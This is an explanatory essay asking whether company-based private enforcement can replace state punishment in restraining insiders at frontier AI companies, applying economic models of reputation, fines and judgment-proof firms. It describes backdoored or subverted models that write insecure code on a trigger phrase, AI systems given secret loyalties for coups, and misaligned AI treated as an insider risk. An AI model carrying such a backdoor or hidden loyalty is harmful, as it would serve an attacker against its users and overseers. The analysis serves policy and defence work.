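# Can private enforcement replace the state in restraining insiders at AI companies?

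## Insiders, insider controls and the two ways of enforcing them

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some of the people who work there have access that no outsider has to the finished models, the code and data behind them, and versions of the models that customers never see. They could steal this technology, damage it or use it for their own ends, all of which the companies' rules forbid. Whether anyone can enforce those rules without police and prisons is an open question. Economists, historians and lawyers were debating versions of it long before AI companies existed.

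An *insider* is a person whose position gives them authorised access to a company's critical systems, secrets or decisions, unlike a hacker or burglar. The US government defines an insider threat as someone who "will use her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to national security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies this definition to AI models as well as to human staff. *Insider controls* are the rules and technical measures that limit what insiders do, record it, or require a second person to approve it.

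There are two ways to enforce such controls. *Private ordering* means making and enforcing rules through contracts, reputation, associations, insurers or auditors, without state punishment. For example, a company dismisses an engineer, or a customer takes its business elsewhere. *State coercion* is enforcement that rests on the state's power to search, compel testimony, seize property and imprison.

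Insider access is worth more at these companies than at most firms because they use their newest models internally before selling them. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026 (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Insiders may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect that some of the most capable future systems may never be released.

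### What a control does

An insider could steal a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. RAND, an American policy research organisation, calls them the crown jewels of an AI company and warns that a thief would have an almost unrestrained ability to abuse them.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a non-binding list, dating from October 2024, of controls it planned to stop a researcher from taking home a copy of the model weights. Under the plan, nobody has permanent high-level access to the weights. A researcher who needs access has to request it, confirm the request on a physical security device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Access is temporary and as narrow as the job allows. Monitoring software records who accesses the files, and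 some of the files are decoys meant to expose anyone who opens them.

A researcher who gets through all that still has to move the copy out of the company's systems. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had by then begun to cap the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold weights. The cap works because the weight files are large. As an illustration, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to transfer at a limit of one megabyte per second, and trying to send it faster would cause a spike in traffic that security staff could see and block.

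If the copy gets out anyway, the company can dismiss the researcher and sue. Neither step recovers the weights, and whoever receives them can retrain the model to remove its safety measures.

Secretly altering a model's training is a different sort of breach, since nothing leaves the company and there may be nothing to notice. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse and which ordinary performance tests tend to reveal, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might write insecure code whenever it meets a certain phrase, and a more capable one might pursue the attacker's interests without any trigger. An insider can subvert a model most easily in the last stage of training, which relies mostly on private data that outsiders cannot access. The paper cites an experiment in which an AI reviewer failed to filter out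 the poisoned training examples even when told exactly how the attack worked and what the tampered model would do.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends three controls against this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It proposes that several people review all the code used in development, that separate teams run separate stages, and that the company take a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends. If the fingerprint later changes, someone has tampered with the file. But the fingerprint can't reveal tampering that happened during training.

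### Staff, leaders and the company itself

The sanctions that might deter an insider depend a good deal on where that insider sits.

Staff with privileged access, such as researchers, engineers and contractors, are the easiest insiders to sanction. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes that their legitimate access spares them the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. An employer can dismiss them the same day. They may forfeit shares, and the few other companies doing similar work may refuse to hire them. They can also be sued or prosecuted. These sanctions are less effective against someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service, since that person really works for the service. Companies cannot easily screen such people out either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) judges the commercial background checks that most technology firms use to be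 insufficient against state-backed infiltrators.

Insider controls are harder to enforce against the leaders who oversee them. A company can dismiss staff who break its controls, but dismissing the chief executive formally falls to the board, which must learn what has happened and be willing to act. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security measures, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would examine them. Accountants use the term *management override* for the ability of those in charge to bypass the controls that bind everyone else. Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious insider threat and wants security that holds even against them. Banerjee and Aarne weigh the threats a little more evenly, noting that junior engineers have direct access to the training systems and attract much less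 attention than a chief executive does.

Some companies have partly addressed the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect part of its board, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must now also brief the trust regularly. These measures help the trustees learn what is happening at the company, but removing a chief executive would still take a board vote.

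Finally, the company can act as a whole, with its board, managers and staff all going along. It might drop a control to ship a model sooner. Nobody is then breaking an internal rule, because the company has changed the rule, so it has no reason to dismiss anyone. Pressure has to come from outside, from customers, insurers, auditors, other companies or a regulator. The state can fine a company but cannot imprison one, so a prosecutor who wants a prison sentence has to find individuals to charge. A company that caused a large enough disaster would be *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay for all the harm, and fines or damages beyond what it could pay would not deter it.

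### What an insider might gain

An insider who betrays an ordinary trade secret stands to gain money. With AI, the fear is that some of it may become *decisive technology*, which could give whoever holds it power that others, including governments, could not readily check. Forethought's report, the fullest statement of this fear, describes three routes to such power that reinforce one another. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They could give AI systems secret loyalties, which each generation of systems would build into the next until armies and ministries ran on them. Or leaders could replace their human workforce with AI that is openly loyal to them alone.

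The last of these matters most for enforcement. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and people can refuse. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the report's three authors, says that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with machines no longer has to hold a coalition together. The same is true in a company, where most ways of catching a chief executive's misconduct rely on an employee who notices something odd and objects or tells someone, so automating that employee's job removes the check.

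Forethought wrote in April 2025 that each of the three routes required AI far more capable than any that existed then, and two of them also require governments or armies to adopt the systems widely. It still argues, reasonably, that the safeguards should be in place before AI becomes that capable, because a leader who already has an overwhelming advantage can remove them.

### Race pressure

A company may hesitate to bind its own leaders, even if the danger is large, partly because controls slow its work. A second approval takes time, and compartments keep researchers from seeing each other's work. Competition adds to this reluctance because a company that tightens its controls bears the burden alone, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the added safety. This effect is called *race pressure*.

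Suppose a control costs the company an amount *c* and spares the world an expected harm *B*, of which the company itself would have suffered a fraction *s*. Left to itself, the company adopts the control only if *sB* is greater than *c*, but society as a whole gains whenever *B* is greater than *c*. The company therefore won't pay for a control that costs between *sB* and *B*, even though it is worth having. The fraction *s* is fairly high for controls against theft of weights, because the company would lose its own product. It may be close to zero for a control that stops the chief executive from misusing a model, and the chief executive also decides whether to adopt that control.

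In a paper that Lawfare quotes, Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors described the general pattern as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each sees an advantage in not doing so. Anthropic acted on this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and adds that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

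The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a three-column table listing thresholds of AI capability, what the company plans to do at each threshold regardless of its rivals, and what the whole industry ought to do. Controls that would bind insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" appear in the industry column. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to that column unilaterally, though it has made some promises that take effect if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. This evidence calls for caution, because a company has an obvious interest in saying that competition limits what it can do, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, had not yet arisen. Still, Anthropic has put the control in writing without promising to adopt it alone, as the algebra predicts.

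### Four tasks

Enforcement requires someone to set the rule, detect breaches, punish them and, where possible, physically stop them. A body that is good at one of these jobs may be useless at another.

Companies now set most of the rules and can change them quickly. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Forethought notes that company policies are easy to adopt and drop, while laws are hard to pass and repeal. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company acknowledges that it made the change because defending against sophisticated insiders requires more investment than it has yet made.

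The company is also better placed to detect violations, at least by staff, because it owns the logs. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by insiders. An outside auditor sees what the company chooses to show. But a government can compel disclosure, and its intelligence agencies may know that an applicant works for a foreign power when no employer could find out.

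Private bodies can punish people only by taking away what they get from dealing with them, such as a job, shares or a good name. The state can also imprison people, but it is unclear how far existing law covers insiders who subvert AI models. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies where a foreign government is involved, but that, as far as they know, no court has tested the main computer-crime statute against an employee who used authorized access to subvert a model.

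Who can physically stop a breach depends on whether the technology has left the company's machines. While it is still there, the company can act faster than any police force. When contractors misused a route to Anthropic's models in 2026, the route stayed open for weeks because detection was slow, but the company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Once a copy has left, only the state can lawfully break down a door to seize it or lock up the person who took it. Imprisonment is a form of *incapacitation*, which prevents further harm by removing someone's ability to act, whether or not the threat of it deterred them. Neither the company nor the state can seize the research insights behind AI models once they leak, and a RAND study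 notes that these are partly in people's heads and can leak in conversation.

### Substitute or complement

The case for private enforcement is that it is faster and better informed. A company knows which of its accounts can read the weights, and it can suspend an employee on a suspicion too weak to convince a jury. It can also change a rule within weeks when the technology changes. Some close-knit trading communities have kept their members honest with little help from courts, though AI companies may not resemble them. There is also a political argument against leaving enforcement to the government, since its own leaders might attempt a coup. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials, alongside company leaders, among those most likely to attempt one using AI.

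Some people think that only criminal penalties are credible because insiders stand to gain so much. On this view, losing a salary or a shareholding matters little compared with gaining control of a decisive technology, and a person who expects to succeed will not need a job reference. Private sanctions are also weakest against leaders, who control how they are imposed, whereas prison applies to everyone in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne think the threat of prosecution has some deterrent effect, although they still rate insider attacks as moderately likely and doubt that market incentives alone will produce the necessary defences. However, a person who expects to control the state has little reason to fear its prisons, so criminal law too must be enforced before the attempt succeeds.

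Much of this disagreement is about whether private enforcement is a *substitute* for the state or a *complement* to it. It is a substitute if it would still restrain insiders without the state. It is a complement if each makes the other work better, for example when a company's logs become a prosecutor's evidence. The two are hard to tell apart because much private enforcement happens in the *shadow of the law*, meaning that it works partly because a court or regulator backs it. A confidentiality agreement is a private contract, but an engineer who ignores it will eventually face a judge's order. A bad reputation among employers, by contrast, is a penalty that doesn't require a court.

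Existing AI law mixes the two, in that the state enforces rules that the company writes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their own internal use of models. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company could apparently comply with both without changing its chief executive's access.

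## Economic models of reputation and repeated dealing

Even when no court will enforce a promise, a person may keep it because breaking it would lose them future business. In economists' models of this choice, the person compares the one-off gain from cheating with the present value of everything they would later have earned from the relationship, and stays honest if the future earnings are worth more.

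### The premium that a cheat forfeits

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied this reasoning to firms whose customers cannot judge a product before buying it. They assumed that managers care only about money and that no court enforces promises of quality, so a customer who gets a shoddy product can only stop buying. They also assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

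Even so, firms will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost. Suppose a good product costs $10 to make, a shoddy one costs $6, and the price is $10. An honest firm makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can gain $4 a unit by cheating before they do. If customers pay $10.40 instead, an honest firm earns 40 cents a year on each yearly sale. At an interest rate of 10%, 40 cents a year forever is worth $4 today, which equals the one-off saving from cheating. At any higher price, the firm earns more by staying honest. Klein and Leffler compare the extra 40 cents to protection money.

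A price above cost attracts new firms. They can't charge less, because customers would take a lower price as a sign that the firm meant to cheat. Instead they compete by spending on things that are worthless to a firm without customers, such as advertising or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. This spending uses up the profit from the premium and becomes a *hostage*, something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its promise.

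The revenue an AI company would lose if customers left acts as a hostage for its good behavior. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers discover poor quality as soon as they use the product, but a business that pays for access to an AI model could use it for years without learning that the chief executive can bypass the controls on it. If the chief executive did misuse the AI model, most of the harm might fall on people who were never customers. The threat of losing customers therefore gives a company more reason to sell a good AI model than to maintain good insider controls.

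Klein and Leffler also assume, in a footnote, that theft is impossible. They study promises in a setting where the state still protects property. An engineer who copies model weights both breaks a promise to the employer and steals from it, so we can learn little from their result about a world in which nobody could arrest that engineer.

### A judge without police

In Klein and Leffler's market, everyone hears about a cheat. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked what happens when traders don't hear about cheating. Their example was the Champagne fairs, where merchants from much of Europe traded in the 12th and 13th centuries. In their model, no two traders ever meet twice. If both sides of a trade are honest, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. Someone who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes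 a loss. Since nobody can learn anything about a stranger's past, everyone cheats every time.

Adding a judge who keeps records changes the result, even though the judge cannot force anyone to do anything. Before a trade, each merchant pays the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If either has one, there is no honest trade. A merchant whose partner cheats can complain, at some cost, and the judge investigates and awards damages. The cheat may refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and no one will trade honestly with the cheat again.

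Each merchant has a selfish reason to play their part. Only those who paid for a check may complain, so merchants keep checking. Damages exceed the cost of complaining, so victims complain, but they are low enough that a cheat would rather pay than give up trading. For all this to hold, the value of future trade, after fees, must at least equal the extra gain from cheating. It must also at least equal what it costs a cheat to pay damages that just cover the victim's complaint. In one of the paper's examples, the system works even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, as long as merchants value the next trade at 90% or more of the current one.

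Private enforcement also depends on an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist a judge who threatens to damage their reputations, because anyone who pays once can expect to pay again and is better off refusing. They found it harder to stop a merchant with an unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it. In *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, Dixit (2009) calculates what a private enforcer must earn to resist a bribe, using the example of a Sicilian mafioso whom traders pay to vouch for strangers. The yearly fee has to exceed the interest on the bribe. Suppose an insider offers an outside reviewer $20 million to overlook a breach. At 10% interest, the reviewer would need to be earning more than $2 million a year from that client, and be sure of losing that income by accepting the bribe.

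A model like this proves that private judges could keep strangers honest if its assumptions hold, but historical evidence is needed to show whether they did so in Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced the contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating. They think states later took over because a government that can seize property or jail a debtor spares every trader from having to check every partner.

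### The calculation for one insider

Adam Smith, whom Klein and Leffler quote, noticed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill, because people trusted them with precious metals. The same logic gives a condition under which the threat of losing a well-paid job will restrain an insider.

Let *w* be the amount by which the insider's yearly pay exceeds what they would earn in their next best job. Let *r* be their discount rate, which is how much less they value money for each year they have to wait for it. Let *p* be the chance that the employer detects the breach, and *G* the one-off gain from it. An extra *w* every year, forever, is worth *w*/*r* today. An insider who cheats gets *G* and loses *w*/*r* with probability *p*, so permanent exclusion from such work deters them if

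*p* × *w*/*r* ≥ *G*.

Suppose *w* is $1 million, *r* is 10% and *p* is 0.5. The lost pay is worth $10 million, so the expected loss is $5 million, which outweighs a $3 million bribe but not a $20 million one.

The result depends heavily on what the insider could earn elsewhere. If a rival company would hire them for only $100,000 a year less, *w* falls to $100,000 and the deterrent shrinks from $5 million to $500,000. Dismissal by one employer is therefore a weak threat unless other employers also refuse to hire the insider.

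The deterrent also depends on how long the insider expects the job to last. If the insider expects it to last only three more years, the lost pay is worth about $2.49 million and the deterrent is about $1.24 million. Uncertainty has a similar effect. *Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture notes by Dixit (2007), treats the risk of dropping out of the market as part of a person's discount rate. If the insider sees a 20% chance each year that the job will disappear, the deterrent is about $1.33 million.

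These figures are illustrative, and the real ones cannot be derived from the inequality. The inequality also leaves out conscience, loyalty and ideology. Klein and Leffler deliberately assumed purely selfish managers to isolate the effect of money, while Dixit's 2009 paper considers evidence that people feel shame at cheating and will pay to punish cheats. Many engineers would presumably refuse $20 million to copy the weights, but someone who works for a foreign state, or who believes the model should be public, might do it for nothing.

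### When there is no next period

The *final-period problem* is the loss of restraint when a person no longer expects to need future dealings with those they might cheat. Suppose everyone knows the year in which a firm will close. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can keep the firm honest in that year, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality. The firm then has no future profits to protect in the year before, so it cheats in that year too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Klein and Leffler add that a premium may still work if nobody knows the closing date.

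People at frontier AI companies may have a rough idea of when their careers in the industry will end. An engineer who expects AI to take over their job in three years, or anyone who already plans to leave, is in the same position as the insider whose deterrent was $1.24 million.

Decisive technology makes the problem much worse. It raises *G* far above any salary and can make future dealings irrelevant. An insider who had gained a hold over governments would no longer need the job, so detection and exclusion could hurt them only if the attempt failed. Suppose an insider values success at $10 billion and gives it a 1% chance. Their expected gain is $100 million, ten times the pay they would lose in the example above, even if failure meant certain exclusion.

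Klein and Leffler accept that their mechanism breaks down at such extremes, and give money as an example. Printing another note costs almost nothing and a private issuer could gain enormously by printing too many, so governments have generally taken over issuing money, which Klein and Leffler call a "far from costless solution". They put police and fire protection in the same group. Model weights resemble money because another copy costs almost nothing, but the comparison doesn't show that governments should build the models themselves. Klein and Leffler also allow for public rules on private firms.

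### What a company can change

A company can try to raise *p*, raise *w* or reduce what any one person could take.

Better monitoring raises *p*, but *p* cannot go above 1. In the example even certain detection puts only $10 million at stake, so the $20 million bribe still wins. It matters more *when* the company detects the breach. If it catches the insider before the copy leaves the building, the insider loses *G* as well, and the condition for deterrence becomes

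*p* × *w*/*r* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*.

A two-in-three chance of catching the insider in time is then enough to deter them from taking the $20 million bribe. For a prize of $1 billion, the chance would have to be slightly over 99%. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* uses a condition of this kind for officials who lose the bribe if they are caught. A court that confiscated the money afterwards would have the same effect on a paid thief, so here state power makes the private penalty a stronger deterrent. Confiscation would have no such effect on someone who wanted the technology itself and had already used it.

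Detection often relies on colleagues, who may keep quiet. Dixit's 2009 paper gives the example of Princeton's honour code, which requires students to report cheating in exams. In surveys, over 60 percent said they would not turn in a friend. Strong protection at one company may also send thieves to another. Dixit describes the same flaw in private guards, who divert thieves to unguarded properties, whereas the state's protection in principle covers everyone.

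Higher pay soon becomes very expensive. With *p* at 0.5, deterring the $20 million bribe would require the company to pay everyone with the same access $4 million a year more than their next best job. For a $1 billion prize, the premium would be $200 million a year per person. Wadho (2012), in *Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring*, found in a model of public officials that deterring bribery through wages can cost so much that the government does better to tolerate some of it. An AI company can hardly tolerate some theft if a single theft would be a disaster. Shares that employees forfeit on dismissal also add to what an insider would lose, but they too are small compared with the largest prizes.

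Splitting access helps most because it reduces *G* for each person. If copying the weights takes five people, a $20 million bribe comes to $4 million each, which is less than the $5 million deterrent. The briber also has to approach all five, and any of them might report it. A large enough bribe could still exceed the deterrent, since $1 billion would cover almost 200 people at just over $5 million each. Against the largest bribes, the protection comes mainly from the chance that someone refuses or reports the offer.

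That chance shrinks if AI replaces the approvers, as Tom Davidson warned it could replace soldiers and officials. Also, split access restrains leaders only if they cannot turn it off.

### Why private enforcement weakens as groups grow

Exclusion works only if the people the cheat would deal with next hear about the cheating and care about it. This condition is easier to meet in a small trade, such as diamond dealing, than in a large one. *Lawlessness and Economics* (Dixit 2004), a book about how people trade where the state's law is weak or absent, includes a model that explains why.

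The traders in this model sit around a circle, and the distance between them stands for social or business distance as well as geography. They meet near neighbours more often than distant strangers but gain more from trading with the strangers. When someone cheats, the victim spreads the news, which fades with distance. As a result, traders are honest with partners within a certain distance and cheat anyone beyond it.

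In Dixit's model, traders are located around a circle, and if the circle is small enough, everyone is honest with everyone. When the circle grows beyond that size, the distance over which people stay honest usually shrinks, so they cheat some partners they would have treated honestly in a smaller circle. News from a victim on the far side may not reach some of the people near the cheat, so the cheat can go on trading with them. The cheat therefore loses less trade by cheating that victim or someone slightly closer.

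In Dixit's (2003) model, outside enforcement, such as courts, has a cost for every trader it covers and is worth paying for only when the circle of traders is large. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* concludes that "intermediate-size worlds fare worst", because they are too large for reputation to work well but would gain too little from courts to justify the cost. One limitation, listed in his lecture notes, is that the model compares circles of different sizes without describing how a community moves from private to public enforcement.

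The frontier AI industry seems small enough that a researcher fired for theft would have trouble hiding it from other companies. But the researcher's next partner may be outside the industry. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the theft wouldn't object to the betrayal of an employer. The network of people who deal with one another also tends to grow. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2006), in *Legal Institutions and Informal Networks*, show that people want the largest network that can sustain cooperation, because it offers better partners, even though any two members become less likely to meet again. An AI company makes the same tradeoff when it brings in more contractors and suppliers.

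Adding some law doesn't always help. Dixit's lecture notes describe partners with an informal agreement who would fall back on a formal contract if one of them broke it. A slightly better formal contract makes the fallback less bad, so each partner has less to lose by cheating, and the informal agreement may collapse. A weak legal minimum for insider controls could have this effect on an AI company that had voluntarily promised more. Customers who stopped believing the promise could still rely on the minimum, so fewer would leave. This is an argument against weak laws more than against law in general. MacLeod, surveying research on both kinds of enforcement, finds that better law would often increase what the parties produce together.

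## Economic models of punishment when harm exceeds the wrongdoer's wealth

A court can take more from an insider than an employer can, including savings and a house, but nobody can lose more money than they have. Some of the breaches people fear at AI companies would do more harm than any engineer, and perhaps any company, could pay for. Economists have worked out how limited wealth weakens deterrence and when it makes prison worth its cost.

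### Fines and expected punishment

Most of this work starts from Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, cited here in its reprinted version (Becker 1974). The essay assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Offenders need not have unusual motives, because they may simply have more to gain or less to lose than other people. The *expected punishment* deters them. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

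Since some offenders escape, the ones the state catches have to pay more than the harm they did. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Steven Shavell, 2003) sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of punishment. In Shavell's example, a firm could spend $10,000 to prevent $25,000 of pollution damage, but the authorities have only a 5% chance of tracing the pollution, so the right fine is $500,000. If the firm owns only $100,000, its expected fine is at most $5,000, which is less than the cost of prevention, so it pollutes.

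Fines can also fail to deter a rich insider. Suppose an engineer owns $20 million and could gain $15 million by selling access to a model, with a 50% chance of getting caught. The buyer pays into a foreign account that no court can reach. The engineer would lose the original $20 million if caught, an expected loss of $10 million, which is less than the gain, so they go ahead. A fine would have to exceed $30 million to deter them, which is more than a court could collect. If the court could also recover the $15 million, the expected loss would be $17.5 million and the sale would no longer be worthwhile. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether the engineer can hide the payment.

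Adding a prison term that the engineer dreads as much as losing $30 million raises the expected punishment by $15 million, to $25 million, so the engineer is better off staying honest. To deter such engineers, the state would have to catch more than 75% of them without the prison term, but only more than 30% with it.

### When prison is worth its cost

A fine moves money from one person to another. Prison takes money to build and run, stops the prisoner from working, and makes the prisoner suffer, which also counts as a loss. In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1982) therefore conclude that the state should raise the fine as far as it can before adding any prison time.

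*Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell 1985) uses this reasoning to explain when prison is needed, mainly when the fine that would deter someone is more than they own. This is more likely when the offender has a good chance of escaping punishment or a lot to gain. Insiders at AI companies may be wealthy by ordinary standards, but the technology they handle could be worth far more than everything they own, and a careful thief might never be caught.

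Longer prison sentences are a poor substitute for catching more people. Shavell notes in his 2003 book chapters that much of the pain of prison may come early, from humiliation and the stigma of having been imprisoned at all, and that people discount distant years. If the second year feels half as bad as the first, a 50% chance of two years deters less than the certainty of one year. This fits the view, which Becker attributes to people with experience as judges, that the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of punishment.

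Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, caused a loss he could never repay. He used his authorised access to build up and hide huge bets that the bank had not approved, and in 2008 the bank lost about €4.9 billion closing them. In 2010 a court sentenced him to prison and ordered him to repay the whole amount. An appeal court later cut this to €1 million, about 0.02% of the loss, after finding that the bank's weak controls had contributed. Even that was a lot for one former employee. His case is better evidence that damages fail than that prison works, since the threat of prison had not stopped him.

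### Why an employer's penalties fall short

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain why it can still be useful for the state to punish a company's staff when the company has to pay for all the harm they cause and so already has every reason to discipline them.

In the paper's example, taking care costs an employee $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%, which prevents $15,000 of harm on average. After an accident, the employer can at most withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Taking care makes the employee three percentage points less likely to lose that pay, which is worth only about $970 to them, so they don't take care. If the state can also fine them $100,000, taking care is worth about $4,000 to them, so they do.

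The state can jail people who don't pay a criminal fine, so it can collect money that an employer can't. Someone facing jail will use up their savings and borrow from relatives to pay. If they only owe money to a former employer, they can hide their assets, and they will seldom be jailed for failing to borrow.

The employer benefits too, because accidents become rarer. Staff demand higher pay to make up for the risk of a fine, but the cost of employing each person, including the employer's liability for accidents, still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. By the same reasoning, an AI company might welcome criminal penalties for staff who steal model weights. But making the company pay more than the harm would not improve its control of its staff, because it is already using the strongest penalties it has.

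Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only if they were careless, and make the company pay whether or not anyone was at fault. An employee who meets the required standard is then not punished, and the state can threaten prison without often having to use it. If courts make mistakes, however, the threat may make employees too cautious or lead them to avoid useful work.

This argument fits an engineer who breaks the rules of a company that wants to enforce them. It applies less well to a chief executive, who can override those rules. It also depends on the company having to pay for all the harm, which gives it the reason to discipline anyone.

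### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm just like one that does $30,000. His larger example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only $100 million. So it may build a plant that it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

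Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Insider controls would reduce the chance to 1%. That would cut expected harm by $5 billion, but it would cut the company's expected loss by only $0.5 billion, because it can lose at most $50 billion. If the controls cost $2 billion, the company won't adopt them.

So far the example assumes *strict liability*, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. A *negligence* rule, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, gives it a stronger incentive to adopt the controls. If courts treat the controls as reasonable care, adopting them removes the whole 2% chance of losing $50 billion, which is worth $1 billion to the company. That is twice the benefit under strict liability, but still too little to justify the controls. The company would have to be worth $100 billion to adopt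 them under a negligence rule, and $200 billion under strict liability.

Whether real AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout is unsure about OpenAI and thinks Anthropic may be an exception among the smaller companies, because either might be able to raise the money from investors if they didn't panic. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the market for AI insurance, but his conclusion that the largest companies could pay does little to promote that market.

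His figures date from mid-2025, when OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025. Its projections also implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026. Claims could also be far larger than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, a sum that would bankrupt any company in the world.

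### Making companies bear more of the risk

Two traditional remedies are to require a minimum level of assets and to make liability insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds drawbacks in both. Either requirement may shut out companies with few assets, even ones whose work is worth the risk. Insurance makes a company pay for the risk through its premiums, but it improves the company's behaviour only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise the company may take less care than before because the insurer now bears the loss, a problem called *moral hazard*.

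The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI companies pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system caused a smaller harm of a kind associated with a much larger one, courts would award *punitive damages* on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

In the example above, the company could not pay $450 billion of the $500 billion. Suppose it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20% chance of causing a near miss. Because a near miss is ten times as likely, punitive damages of $45 billion for each one, a tenth of the unpaid amount, would make up the shortfall. If the $2 billion controls halve both chances, they save the company an expected $5 billion, the same as they save society, so it adopts them.

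The scheme needs near misses to be fairly common. If they were only twice as likely as the catastrophe, the punitive damages would have to be $225 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. Weil accepts that his proposal would deter little if companies expected few near misses, and that a company might learn to prevent them without making a catastrophe much less likely. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the proposal may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, that courts would estimate the correlation badly, and that companies might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on precautions. An insider breach may also leave nobody able to sue, because no outsider has suffered a loss if security staff stop an engineer before the weights leave the building.

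If an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, Friedman would make the other AI companies cover them, each in proportion to its own estimated riskiness. US states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies that fail. Suppose the company in the example has nine rivals together worth $450 billion. The controls would save the rivals an expected $4.5 billion, so the rivals would have reason to press the company to adopt the controls and could even afford to pay for them.

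The main objection is moral hazard, since a company might be more reckless if its rivals covered its losses. Friedman would prefer that the rivals pay nothing until the company has exhausted its own money. This answers the objection because the company then has as much to lose as it does today. He also considers having the rivals pay sooner, in case the company's collapse would hand its technology to someone worse, but this would weaken the answer. A harder problem is that the rivals would need to know how well the company controls its insiders, and few companies want competitors reading their access logs. And if courts rarely hold AI companies liable, as Friedman acknowledges, the rivals are unlikely to have to pay.

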